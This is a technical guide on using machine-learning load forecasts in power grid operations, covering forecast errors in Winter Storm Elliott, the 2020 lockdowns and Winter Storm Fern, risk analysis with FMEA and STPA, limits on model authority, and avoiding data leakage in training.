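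The final forecast for the 24th was about 2,300 MW below a preliminary figure of 124,000 MW from two days before. According to a presentation by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz, PJM's forecast at 05:45 on the 23rd for eight o'clock the next morning was only 119,745 MW, which was 8.6% too low. The forecast had therefore dropped below both figures before rising again. The public record does not show which of these changes came from the models, new weather forecasts or staff, so the whole reduction cannot be confidently attributed to staff.

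PJM names two main causes, the extreme weather and the holiday, but does not say how many megawatts each contributed. Forecasters had predicted the cold as early as 14 December, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC. To separate weather error from model error, PJM would have to rerun its models with the actual temperatures, as East Bay Community Energy did after the 2020 heatwave, but its account of the error includes no such rerun. The gap in the training records is the best-supported explanation, but PJM has not published enough to calculate how much it contributed.

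The forecast error alone would probably not have caused an emergency. PJM began the 23rd with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity, 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak. But generator outages rose from 13,449 MW before dawn to 33,040 MW by six in the evening, an increase roughly twice the size of the forecast error. By the next morning about 47,000 MW was unavailable, nearly a quarter of the fleet. In 92% of cases the owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice or reported the outage afterwards. FERC found that nearly 80% of the generating units that failed did so at temperatures above their documented minimums.

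PJM's operators cut exports, called on reserves, borrowed up to 1,500 MW from northeastern neighbours and ordered plants to run above their normal maximum. They also called on customers who had agreed to reduce demand in an emergency. They expected 4,336 MW of reductions on the 23rd and got about 1,100 MW, then expected about 7,400 MW on the 24th and got about 2,400 MW. An operator relying on the expected figures would have overestimated the remaining margin, though no load-forecasting model was involved.

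Utilities to the south and west of PJM had to disconnect customers, though PJM itself did not. Together they cut off more than 5,400 MW, which FERC and NERC call the largest controlled disconnection in the history of the eastern grid. One of these utilities, Duke Energy Carolinas, had forecast load about 10% too low, according to the consultancy ScottMadden.

### The lockdowns of 2020

During a lockdown, a Tuesday with ordinary spring weather no longer had the usual load for such a day. A forecasting model's inputs looked normal, but their relationship to load had changed.

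The clearest figures come from EDF, the main electricity provider in France, which forecasts load with a generalised additive model, a sum of smooth curves fitted to past data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports that such models usually had an average error of about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown, the uncorrected error was about 5%, and experts had to adjust the forecasts. There is no reason to think that weather forecasts became five times worse then, so most of the increase must have come from the model's reliance on past behaviour.

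Figures from system operators are harder to interpret because published forecasts can include changes by staff, so their errors are not necessarily the model's alone. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared the errors operators reported in April 2019 and April 2020. CAISO's forecasts went from 1.28% too high to 5.39% too high. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the average error became smaller but changed direction. A German dispatcher who still added a little to the forecast out of habit would have made it worse.

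*The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reached a different conclusion about California, finding that the state's mean forecast error was considerably smaller in 2020 than in 2019. However, it used daily means of hourly errors from January to April, so forecasts that were too high in some hours may have cancelled out forecasts that were too low in others. This makes the California figure weak evidence on its own. The same paper found larger errors in New York and Florida in the four weeks after stay-at-home orders. By May, errors had returned to their earlier level in New York but not in Florida.

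An experiment can remove the effect of human judgement. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained neural networks of three designs on data from 2009 to 2018, used 2019 for validation and tested them on 2020. Most did worse on average than in an earlier test, despite an extra year of training data, and their errors increased in spring and summer. During the lockdown, errors increased most for an LSTM and a design called N-BEATS, and much less for a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all along a series. Design clearly affected how much the errors increased, but one dataset is not enough to recommend a design for the next shock.

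Part of the error came from missing information. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that adding data on people's movements reduced errors during lockdown by two to four percentage points. Before 2020, few forecasters had a reason to collect such data. Some models that updated automatically as new load readings arrived also regained accuracy.

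### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

When the next comparable storm arrived, PJM's forecasts were too high. On 22 January 2026, PJM forecast 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th, well above its winter record of about 144,000 MW. Load during the event peaked at 140,049 MW, on 29 January, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

This time PJM published enough to roughly divide the error by cause. The effective temperature on the 27th, which allows for wind, was 6°F warmer than forecast. In defending its forecast, PJM said that it had expected the day to be two degrees colder than the record day in January 2025, and that this added about 2,000 MW. At that rate of 1,000 MW per degree, the temperature error accounts for about 6,000 MW of a miss of at least 7,300 MW. The remaining 1,300 MW or more could have come from the models, staff or missing data, and PJM's review does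 not separate them.

The forecasts lacked data on building closures. PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a few hours before the morning peak. The announcements have no common format, and PJM finds it difficult to estimate their effect on demand in megawatts. PJM also says remote work has made closures more common. Better model training would not solve this problem, because the closures have not been announced when the forecast is due.

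The error persisted as the storm went on. PA Environment Daily (2026) reported that on 27 January PJM expected 148,000 MW of load on the 30th. This forecast was at least 8,000 MW too high, and the effective temperature was again 5°F warmer than predicted.

Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, list four days in January when PJM's day-ahead forecast missed the peak by more than 3%. Three of the forecasts were too high, the worst by 7.65%, about as large as the errors during Elliott. They attribute the misses on 27 and 28 January to warmer weather than expected. On 20 January, the day after a public holiday, demand was lower than forecast despite colder temperatures. The temperature forecast cannot explain that miss, so the cause was either the models or the staff's allowance for the holiday.

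PJM had drawn a similar distinction a month earlier. For a cold spell in December 2025, its *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists two separate difficulties: modelling load in the season's first cold weather, and temperatures lower than forecast.

PJM had to decide by the morning of 23 January which gas plants to commit for the period up to the 27th, so it prepared for a peak that did not occur. PJM (2026) has since answered complaints about uplift, the payments that cover a plant's costs when market prices do not, and has begun a lessons-learned exercise. Supply was better than in 2022, with about 13% of generation out of service. James Robb, NERC's chief executive, told Congress that no operator had to disconnect customers (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). Milder cold than forecast and widespread closures had made the forecasts wrong, and he credited both with relieving pressure on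 the system.

PJM's models may have had better data to learn from by the time of Fern. If PJM still trains its models on three years of data ending in the summer, the training data for the models used during Fern included Elliott. On the same schedule, the training data for the winter of 2026–27 includes Fern but no longer includes Elliott.

### Data centres

Data centres make past load records less useful for forecasting in two ways. They add demand that depends much less on temperature than heating does, so a model trained on older records will tend to forecast too low until developers retrain it. The grid can also lose a large load within moments when a fault briefly lowers its voltage and a data centre's protective equipment switches the site to backup power. Weather and calendar inputs cannot predict this loss.

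NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describes numerous such losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, none of which planning studies had predicted. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that two of the losses in 2025 exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW. In May 2026 NERC was due to issue an alert, only the third of its level, with seven "essential actions", including better models of these loads and equipment to record how the loads behave during faults.

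The planning studies went wrong in these events because engineers lacked accurate data on how the sites would respond. Those studies simulate the grid with equations, so their errors are not evidence that learned models failed. NERC reports the megawatts lost but not the resulting error in operators' forecasts, so the effect on learned models can only be inferred. The events probably affect training data, because unless someone marks the event, a sudden drop of 1,000 MW enters the load history as if customers had wanted less power that hour.

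### What the public record covers

Public inquiries follow large disturbances and concentrate on their main causes. The FERC and NERC report on Elliott is more than 150 pages long, but its contents list shows about three pages of chronology and one of analysis on short-term load forecasts. Robb named generator outages, system performance and dependence on gas as subjects for the joint review of Fern, but not load forecasting.

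PJM's internal review of Winter Storm Elliott covered seven topics, including forecasting. Of its 30 recommendations, the one under load forecasting was to "evaluate opportunities for improvements" in extreme weather. PJM had charged generators $1.8 billion for failing to perform, and settlement talks were under way. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023), staff would therefore redirect public discussion if it strayed into those disputes. Confidentiality also limits what FERC learns from NERC's data-centre alert. Companies must answer the alert, but NERC combines and anonymises their answers before passing them on.

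Routine statistics are more regular but can hide the worst days. PJM's average error at the daily peak was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). In January 2026 it was 1.87%, although one forecast that month missed by 7.65%. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told S&P Global that average error is the wrong measure because the misses are what matter.

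None of these reports describes a learned model for screening or alarms failing in a control room. Few control rooms may depend on such models yet. Failures may also go publicly unreported, since a believable wrong answer does not by itself trigger an inquiry, and reserves or an alert operator will usually prevent harm. Errors in load forecasts are easier to see because anyone can compare the forecast with the actual load a day later. But operators rarely publish the model's output before staff changed it, or a rerun with the actual weather. Outsiders need both to tell how much of an error came from the model.

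## Deciding what a model may do and how wrong it may be

An operator can settle most of the limits on a model's use before anyone trains or buys it. The work has five steps:

1. State the operational decision the model will serve.
2. Compare the model with an established method.
3. List what a wrong, late or missing output could cause.
4. Set the model's authority.
5. Write down its operating envelope, error limits and fallback.

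The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which staff have tested the model and may rely on it. The fallback is the simpler method or manual procedure they use outside that range. Error limits come last because they depend on the consequences of an error. A forecast 500 MW too low does little harm to an operator with 1,000 MW to spare, but it can cause an emergency for one with only 300 MW.

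### The decision the model serves

A useful statement of a model's purpose names the decision, the person who makes it, the deadline and whatever else covers a mistake. "Forecast load accurately" is too vague to set limits from.

A fictional grid operator has a peak load of about 20,000 MW every day, kept steady here to simplify the arithmetic. At noon each day, its staff use a load forecast due at 10 a.m. to decide which plants to have ready for the next day. They hold 1,000 MW of reserve above the forecast peak. The forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2% of the peak, or 400 MW.

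The 1,000 MW reserve is 2.5 times the forecast's standard error of 400 MW. If errors are normally distributed around zero, load will exceed the forecast by more than the reserve on about 0.6% of days, or about two days a year. The operator may accept this, since it can also import power or ask customers to cut demand. But the reserve also has to cover plant failures. If a 600 MW plant trips, only 400 MW remains for forecast error, and the chance of running short that day rises to about 16%.

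Other staff may use the same forecast for other decisions, such as when to take a line out for maintenance. The operator should list those uses as well, because an error that is tolerable in one may not be in another.

### Whether an established method would do

The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends checking whether an established capability already meets the need before considering AI. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost, safety and the organisation's capacity to maintain the system.

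For a forecast, the comparison needs to separate ordinary days from difficult ones. Suppose the example operator's existing regression has an average error of 2.5% on ordinary days and 5% in cold snaps, while a neural network averages 1.6% on ordinary days and 8% in cold snaps. Over a year with five very cold days, the network has the lower average error, 1.7% against 2.5%. But in a cold snap, the reserve just covers the regression's typical error of 1,000 MW and would not cover the network's 1,600 MW. The operator could reasonably use the network for most of the year and keep the regression for extreme cold.

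CISA's guidance gives the example of a fictional company considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25%, maintenance costs fell by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10%. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that alarms give staff enough context to act on them.

The example is a good template, but its limits are incomplete. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early, although a missed fault could be much worse. It requires "reliable" detection without giving a figure. A company with many generators could meet all three success measures and still miss a failure that injures someone. The example would be better if it set a minimum share of real failures that the model must flag 30 days ahead and a maximum number of false alarms.

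The detection and false-alarm rates required of a model should depend on how rare failures are. If two generators in a fleet of 100 will fail this year, a model that flags 90% of failing generators and 5% of healthy ones will produce about 1.8 correct warnings and 4.9 false ones. Roughly three in four warnings would be wrong, and planners should know this before they decide how to respond to a warning.

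If a vendor supplies the model, the operator may know little about it. CISA recommends contracts that make vendors:

- describe the AI features in their products and where the models run
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- follow the operator's policy on the use of its data, including for training
- state whether the product works without a constant internet connection
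- let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions

A buyer of a load forecast should also ask for the dates and temperature range of the training records, the errors on the worst days, and notice before each retraining. The operator needs the temperature range to write a sensible operating envelope.

### What a wrong, late or missing output could cause

Engineers have two well-established methods for this step. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part of a system and work out what harm its failure could cause. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from a harm and identify the decisions that could lead to it.

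*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists each function of a system, the ways it could fail, and the effect and cause of each failure. The team scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The product only makes sense if a high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties its likelihood scores to frequencies, from below 0.01% for an unlikely failure to above 5% for an inevitable one.

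An FMEA of the example forecast might include these lines, with illustrative scores:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast by ten | Staff use the regression | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Temperature feed stuck at a mild value | Forecast too low on a cold day | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Forecast 1,600 MW too low in a cold snap | Reserve runs out and customers may lose power | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
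| Forecast at least 500 MW too high on an ordinary day | Operator pays for plants it did not need | 2 | 10 | 9 | 180 |

The least harmful of the wrong forecasts gets the highest risk score because it happens on about one day in ten. Teams should therefore review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk score.

The likelihood scores are also least reliable for large forecast errors, which matter most. If errors followed a normal curve with a standard error of 400 MW, load would exceed the forecast by 1,600 MW about once in 86 years. But PJM's forecasts were about 7% too low on two consecutive days in December 2022.

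FMEA can also treat a learned model too coarsely. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. "Unstable model" gives an engineer little to act on. A team will get more from listing distribution shift, reliance on a coincidental pattern, an unsuitable training objective and other errors of learned models separately, since each needs a different test.

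In STPA, a team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the example operator, the loss is customers without power, and the hazard is too little generating capacity ready to meet load. Next the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders and what information comes back. In the example, a forecaster uses the model's output to inform the staff who commit plants, and those staff send orders to the plants. Meters and weather stations supply the feedback.

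The team then looks for unsafe control actions. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the four standard types: an action is missing, is harmful in itself, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Applied to orders that start and stop plants, they suggest these cases:

- Staff do not order an extra plant to start before a cold morning.
- Staff release a plant for maintenance on a day when they will need it.
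- Staff give six hours' notice to a plant that needs twelve.
- Staff shut the extra plant down after the morning peak, although the evening peak will be higher.

Finally, the team works out how each case could arise and writes requirements to prevent it. Staff might fail to order the extra plant because the model's training data included no such cold, or because a forecaster lowered a correct forecast after several quiet holidays. An FMEA of the software alone would miss the second cause, because no software failed. PJM's staff reasoned in a similar way to this forecaster before Christmas Eve 2022.

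STPA can also reveal safeguards that cause harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of output validation that suppresses correct answers. If the example operator automatically rejected any forecast above its record load, it would reject an accurate forecast of a new record.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so an operator cannot use it to decide whether to hold 1,000 or 2,000 MW of reserve. Analysts who use it also tend to examine the model's output but not how the model was developed. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, mostly vehicles, ships, drones and robots, and counted only two that covered development as well as operation. An analysis that covers only operation can show that a forecast might be too low, but not that developers left the last severe winter out of the training data.

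Qi and colleagues propose an extended version of STPA that treats developers' choices as control actions and examines the layers inside a neural network. In an automatic braking system, it identified an incomplete reward function and badly chosen training settings, neither of which ordinary STPA could find. They rated their method as more comprehensive, but also slower and more difficult. This is weak evidence for the whole method, since they tested it on a single case and scored it themselves. However, adding developers to the control structure takes little effort and addresses a real gap. For controllers trained by trial and error, *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly argues that analysts must reinterpret the standard steps.

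The two methods work best together. STPA can find dangerous situations, including those that people cause, and FMEA scores can help decide which to deal with first. Both methods take time. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners, who worked on social and ethical risks rather than energy, and found that such methods were hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. A model that sorts drone photographs needs a shorter analysis than one that decides which power plants to run.

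### How much authority to give the model

A model's authority is the set of actions its output can trigger without a person's approval. NERC's three modes (decision support, co-pilot and active control) are a useful starting point, but specific permissions are easier to enforce. In the example, the model may fill in a draft forecast but may not change the reserve. The duty forecaster approves or changes the draft before noon, and the commitment software cannot read it until the forecaster has done so.

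CISA recommends limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person must step in.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. Safety standards recommend assuming that a barrier that depends on human action reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, according to *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships and energy equipment, wrote the report for Norway's offshore safety regulator.

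The same standards limit how reliable a company may assume an ordinary control function is. If developers have not built the function to a safety standard, the company must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If an operator is the only barrier, the company therefore cannot claim an accident rate below one in 100 years. A company that tolerates only one accident in 10,000 years needs other barriers to reduce the rate by a further factor of 100, such as an automatic shutdown with its own sensors. An override button that runs on the same hardware as the model would not count as an independent barrier.

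Markussen and colleagues cite research showing that operators become less likely to take over in a critical situation as a system becomes more capable and reliable. They conclude that the industry should explore automating more of its independent barriers. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, which summarizes DNV's guidance, says that giving AI less authority does not always reduce risk, because AI may do a task better or faster than people can.

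The disadvantage of keeping a model advisory depends mainly on how much time people have to act. The example forecaster has two hours to review a day-ahead forecast, so requiring human approval has almost no disadvantage. When a 1,000 MW data centre disconnects, frequency changes within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve a response, but relays and frequency controls that follow written rules already respond at that speed. An operator that keeps its learned models advisory therefore gives up only the improvement that a learned controller might make on those rules. Neither CISA nor DNV gives a figure for that improvement on a working grid, and anyone proposing learned control should have to demonstrate it first.

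There is a stronger case for letting a model act without approval when staff have a few minutes to respond but too many alarms to study each one. The operator can then set different rules for increases and reductions. For example, it might let the model add up to 200 MW of reserve by itself but require a person to approve any reduction, since a shortage does more harm than a surplus. Conventional software outside the model should enforce the 200 MW limit.

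Learned control is harder to make safe on a grid than in many gas plants. If a controller misbehaves in a gas plant, an independent safety system can often shut the process down. Markussen and colleagues contrast this with the system that holds a drilling rig in position, where stopping is unsafe and a second, independent controller has to take over. A grid is more like the rig, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators want to prevent. Grid operators therefore need both a way to switch off a learned controller and a working replacement for it.

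### The operating envelope, error limits and fallback

Suppose the example operator requires only that the average error stay below 2%. When errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 2%, the average size of an error is about 1.6%. If a cold snap also makes the forecast 8%, or 1,600 MW, too low on five days a year, the average rises only to about 1.7%, so the model still passes. But the operator would run out of reserve on about seven days a year instead of two, and on five of those days people would need heating.

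Root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, would rise from 2% to about 2.2%. The model would fail a limit of 2% on that measure but pass a limit of 2.5%. Training can also make the problem worse. The National Academies report explains that learning methods tend to achieve a low overall error by improving performance on common cases in ways that worsen it on rare ones.

Better requirements set separate limits for difficult days and refer to the reserve:

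| Item | Requirement for the example operator |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Forecast temperatures from −9 to 35°C, no public holiday, all temperature feeds working |
| Ordinary days | Average error below 2% |
| Large misses | Load exceeds the forecast by more than 1,000 MW on no more than three days a year |
| Coldest and hottest days in the envelope | Average error no worse than the regression's, and no shortfall above 1,000 MW on past days used for testing |
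| Peak hours | Average error within 100 MW of zero, so that the forecast is not persistently low or high |
| Deadline | A complete forecast by ten |
| Fallback | The regression forecast, with 2,000 MW of reserve in extreme cold |

In this example the training records go down to −12°C, but the envelope stops at −9°C. The margin is there because staff have to judge the next day's conditions from a weather forecast, which may be wrong. Without it, the model could end up outside its training range without warning if the day turned out about 3°C colder than forecast, an error as large as PJM's in January 2026 but in the opposite direction. The National Academies report describes the same problem more generally, saying that a detector that decides whether a system is within its intended conditions will make mistakes if it relies on error-prone sensing.

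Even a model that performs exactly as expected, with errors on different days independent of each other, will exceed the limit of three large misses a year in about one year in five. Staff should therefore review the model after a breach rather than withdraw it automatically. Five large misses in one cold week would be much stronger evidence of a fault than five spread over a year.

CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which an operator returns to a system without AI. For the example operator, either a forecast temperature below −9°C or a missing forecast at ten would trigger the switch. The fallback has to work when the model fails, so it should not depend on the same temperature feed. Its larger reserve costs money, but only on a few days a year. If the regression typically misses by 1,000 MW in a cold snap, a 2,000 MW reserve would cover a miss twice that size.

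### DNV's recommended practice

The operator also needs a way to show that the model meets the requirements and continues to do so. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) is a recommended practice for this. It applies to AI in any industry, and DNV (2026) says the research behind its approach draws on experience with critical infrastructure, including the maritime and energy sectors.

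The method breaks a broad claim, such as "the system is safe", into smaller claims and links each to evidence and assumptions. Hafver's presentation *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025) explained how several companies can share the work. Each produces an assurance module for its own part, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent.

In the example, a weather company might claim that its temperature forecasts are usually within 2°C. The load-forecast vendor's claim of 2% error depends on that claim, and the operator's claim that 1,000 MW of reserve is enough depends on both. If the weather company changes its method, the other two must check their claims again. Hafver also distinguishes testing the AI from testing the system that contains it. Here the system includes the forecaster, the reserve and the fallback, so the model's accuracy is only part of the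 evidence.

The evidence supporting a load-forecasting model needs regular updates because customers and weather change. DNV's ordinary certificates normally last three to five years, but when it launched the practice, DNV said that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate for an AI system. This overstates the problem for most load-forecasting models, whose weights stay fixed between retrainings.

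DNV sells assurance services, and neither its description of the practice nor its 2026 announcement includes evidence that companies using the practice have fewer accidents. The practice also does not cover the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved, so a utility that follows it must still decide who may approve a model, who can withdraw it outside office hours, and who pays for the extra reserve after a withdrawal.

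## Preparing the data and building the model

Once an operator has set its error limits, developers need to build a model that meets them and test it in a way that staff can trust. Data leakage can undermine both. It occurs when developers train or test a model using information that would not be available in service. Such a model can score well in testing and then do worse in service, even if neither the weather nor the customers have changed.

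### Splitting the records by time

Developers in many fields split their records at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing. This works badly for energy data because neighbouring days resemble each other. If a heatwave lasts five days, a random split will typically put four of those days in the training records and one in the test. The model can then do well on the test day by copying the days around it, but in service it has to forecast the first day of a heatwave before the others have happened.

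The fictional operator in the previous section has a forecast with a standard error of 400 MW. Suppose this comes from three independent sources: 240 MW from errors in the weather forecast, 192 MW from week-long conditions missing from the inputs, such as a factory shutdown, and 256 MW from everything else. Independent errors add as squares, and √(240² + 192² + 256²) = 400. Leakage hides some of these sources:

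| How developers test the model | What the test hides | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On a later period, with weather forecasts | Nothing | 400 MW |
| On a later period, with the weather that occurred | Weather error | 320 MW |
| On random days, with the weather that occurred | Weather error and week-long conditions | 256 MW |

The 256 MW figure assumes that the model learns each week's conditions perfectly from the neighbouring days, so a real test would probably understate the error by less. But an operator who relied on it and set the reserve at 2.5 times the figure would hold 640 MW instead of 1,000 MW. Load would then exceed the forecast by more than the reserve on about 20 days a year instead of two.

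Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, found a similar pattern at a solar-powered charging station in Southampton, England. Their model explained 76.5% of the variation in daylight output when they tested it on random days using weather data compiled afterwards. The figure fell to 50.6% when they tested the model only on periods after its training data, and to 45.9% when they also switched to weather forecasts made 24 hours ahead. Some of the first drop may be seasonal, because the later test periods ran only from July to March.

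The split also changed how useful the model looked. When tested on random days, the model's error was 31.2% lower than that of a simple rule that scales the previous day's output by the expected sunlight. When tested on later periods, its error was only 2.9% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers of storm models should hold out whole events for testing. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, predicted how many customers would lose power in each county of the US East Coast. With a random split and weather inputs alone, the average error was about 1,800 customers. It rose to about 2,770 when they held out each event in turn, and no model then meaningfully beat a "null" model that predicts the average of the test records. The null model has an advantage, since nobody would know that average before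 the storm, but the rise in error of about half is by itself strong evidence of leakage.

Some leakage happens before the data are split. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns about smoothing or rescaling the whole record first. For example, a three-day average centred on Tuesday includes Wednesday's load. Developers can avoid this by calculating averages and scaling factors only from data available at the forecast deadline.

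### Using the weather forecasts available at the time

Most of the studies in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) used actual weather rather than forecasts, so the review considers their accuracy over-optimistic. One practical reason, according to *A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023), is that old weather forecasts were not publicly available for the period it studied. A utility can start saving forecasts for its own use. Training on actual temperatures also makes the model give temperature more weight than an uncertain forecast justifies.

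Even an archive of old forecasts can give a model information that was not available at the time. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) studied weather forecasts used for Britain's day-ahead electricity auction, which closes at 09:50 local time. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started running, but the forecast comes out hours later. The 06:00 run of the American GFS model reached customers at about 09:33 Greenwich time. That was 17 minutes before the auction closed in winter, but 43 minutes after it closed in summer, when British clocks are an hour ahead. A developer who picked the latest run by its label would use an unpublished forecast on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days.

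The effect on apparent accuracy ranged from 9% worse to 24% better, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard allowance. Alfalah recommends storing publication times, using only forecasts whose values were final before the deadline, and saving every input as it arrives from now on.

Developers can also use saved forecasts to correct the weather supplier's recurring errors. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes a winning entry that did this. The supplied temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.00°C on average, which was worse than reusing the temperature from the latest available day. The correction reduced the average error to 1.69°C.

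### Marking interventions

Energy records include the effects of operators' actions. If nobody marks these effects, a model learns them as ordinary behaviour. Retraining can repeat the error, as in the earlier example of customers responding to a peak forecast. Staff should log the time, place and size of each intervention, and developers should keep the original reading beside any correction.

When ERCOT disconnected customers to shed load in February 2021, its meters recorded the load it could serve, which was less than customers wanted. A model trained on those hours could learn that extreme cold reduces demand. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2021) puts that month's forecast error below 3%, excluding the load-shedding days (15 to 19 February). Excluding them is reasonable because nobody measured the missing demand, but it also removes some of the hardest days to forecast from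 the error calculation, so developers should say how many days they excluded.

**Demand response.** PJM adds estimated demand reductions back to metered load. One of its summer formulas for estimating them is *PLC* − (*load* × *LF*), where *PLC* is the customer's contribution to an earlier system peak and *LF* is a loss factor that accounts for losses on the wires. Suppose a factory has a *PLC* of 10 MW, uses 6 MW during an event and has a loss factor of 1.03. The formula gives a reduction of about 3.8 MW. If the factory would have used only 7 MW that afternoon anyway, the true reduction was about 1 MW, and the corrected load record is almost 3 MW too high. PJM (2024) acknowledged that these formulas, which match its measure of capacity performance, can make load forecasts less accurate.

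**Curtailment.** Wind and solar farms sometimes produce less than the weather allows, because the grid operator orders it or prices are negative. The simplest way to handle these periods is to exclude them. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) left out all periods of recorded curtailment at British wind farms, in both training and testing. *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) also removed the two hours before and after each curtailed period, to allow for the transition.

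Curtailed hours are harder to exclude when nobody records the curtailment. According to *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (2026), no German statistic covers curtailment that owners choose for market reasons, and a model fitted to all hours would learn the reduced output as normal. For Belgian offshore farms, *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) grouped the training records by wind speed and dropped those below the 5th percentile of power in each group. This removes about 5% of the records whether or not anyone curtailed, so it can remove records of genuine low output and make the model's prediction intervals too narrow.

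Developers can instead estimate what a plant could have produced. *Photovoltaic Model-Based Solar Irradiance Estimators* (2017) did this for a solar installation whose output was curtailed on 12 of 30 training days. A network trained on the raw output had the largest errors. The test lasted only five days, so it is weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

Switching can change the grid's layout, for example by moving 5 MW of customers from one feeder (a local distribution line) to another, without changing anyone's demand. To account for this, developers can forecast the two feeders' combined load or adjust the records to put the 5 MW back on the original feeder. A screening model needs each line's status as an input, because the same generation and demand produce different power flows when the layout changes.

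### Supplying rare conditions

Three years of records might contain only 15 very cold days out of 1,095, or 1.4%. Developers can make errors on those days count ten times as much in training, which raises the days' share of the total weight to about 12%. But if the 15 days came from three cold spells, the model still has only three independent examples, and the extra weight also increases the influence of whatever was peculiar to those spells.

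Reweighting distorts probabilities too. If developers give failures ten times their normal weight when training a maintenance model, the model overstates the odds of failure about tenfold. An output of 50% then means a true chance of about 9%, so developers need to correct the outputs before planners use them.

Simulation can supply data for conditions that have never occurred. It works better for faults and overloads, whose equations engineers know, than for customers' behaviour in record cold. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) covers 119 studies of models that detect, classify or locate faults and other disturbances. Only 16.0% of the studies used real-world data. Real faults are rare, confidentiality rules restrict sharing, and equipment sometimes loses or corrupts recordings during a fault. The surviving recordings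 may therefore underrepresent the worst faults.

Many of the studies also left out basic facts about their data. Oelhaf and colleagues found that 34.5% did not give the voltage level and 52.1% did not give the sampling frequency. In a 50-hertz grid, a device that takes 1,000 readings a second records 20 per cycle, while one that takes 10,000 records 200. An engineer who doesn't know which sampling frequency the developers used cannot tell whether the model suits the utility's relays. The review also found that 7.6% of studies did not name the simulation tool or its version, and 82.5% gave no access to their data, so outsiders could not look there for the missing details.

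Simulated data usually lack noise, missing readings and communication delays, though developers can add all three. Discarding failed simulations leaves a less obvious gap. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared models for optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest plant outputs that keep a grid within its limits. They tried 50,000 patterns of load on each test network and kept only those for which the solver found a solution within the limits. A model trained on such data has no examples of cases without a safe solution, but will still return an answer for one. Developers of a screening model should keep the failed cases and check whether each had no safe solution or the solver failed to find one. They should also set aside some real recordings for testing.

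### Training for unequal costs

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, lets developers penalise shortages more than surpluses. For a forecast *q*, an actual load *y* and a target quantile *τ* between 0 and 1, the loss is:

- *τ*(*y* − *q*) if load is above the forecast
- (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if load is at or below the forecast

Under the earlier rule, developers set *τ* to 20/21, about 95%, if a 1 MW shortfall costs 20 times as much as a 1 MW surplus. Load is then 20 times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it, so raising the forecast further would cost more than it saves.

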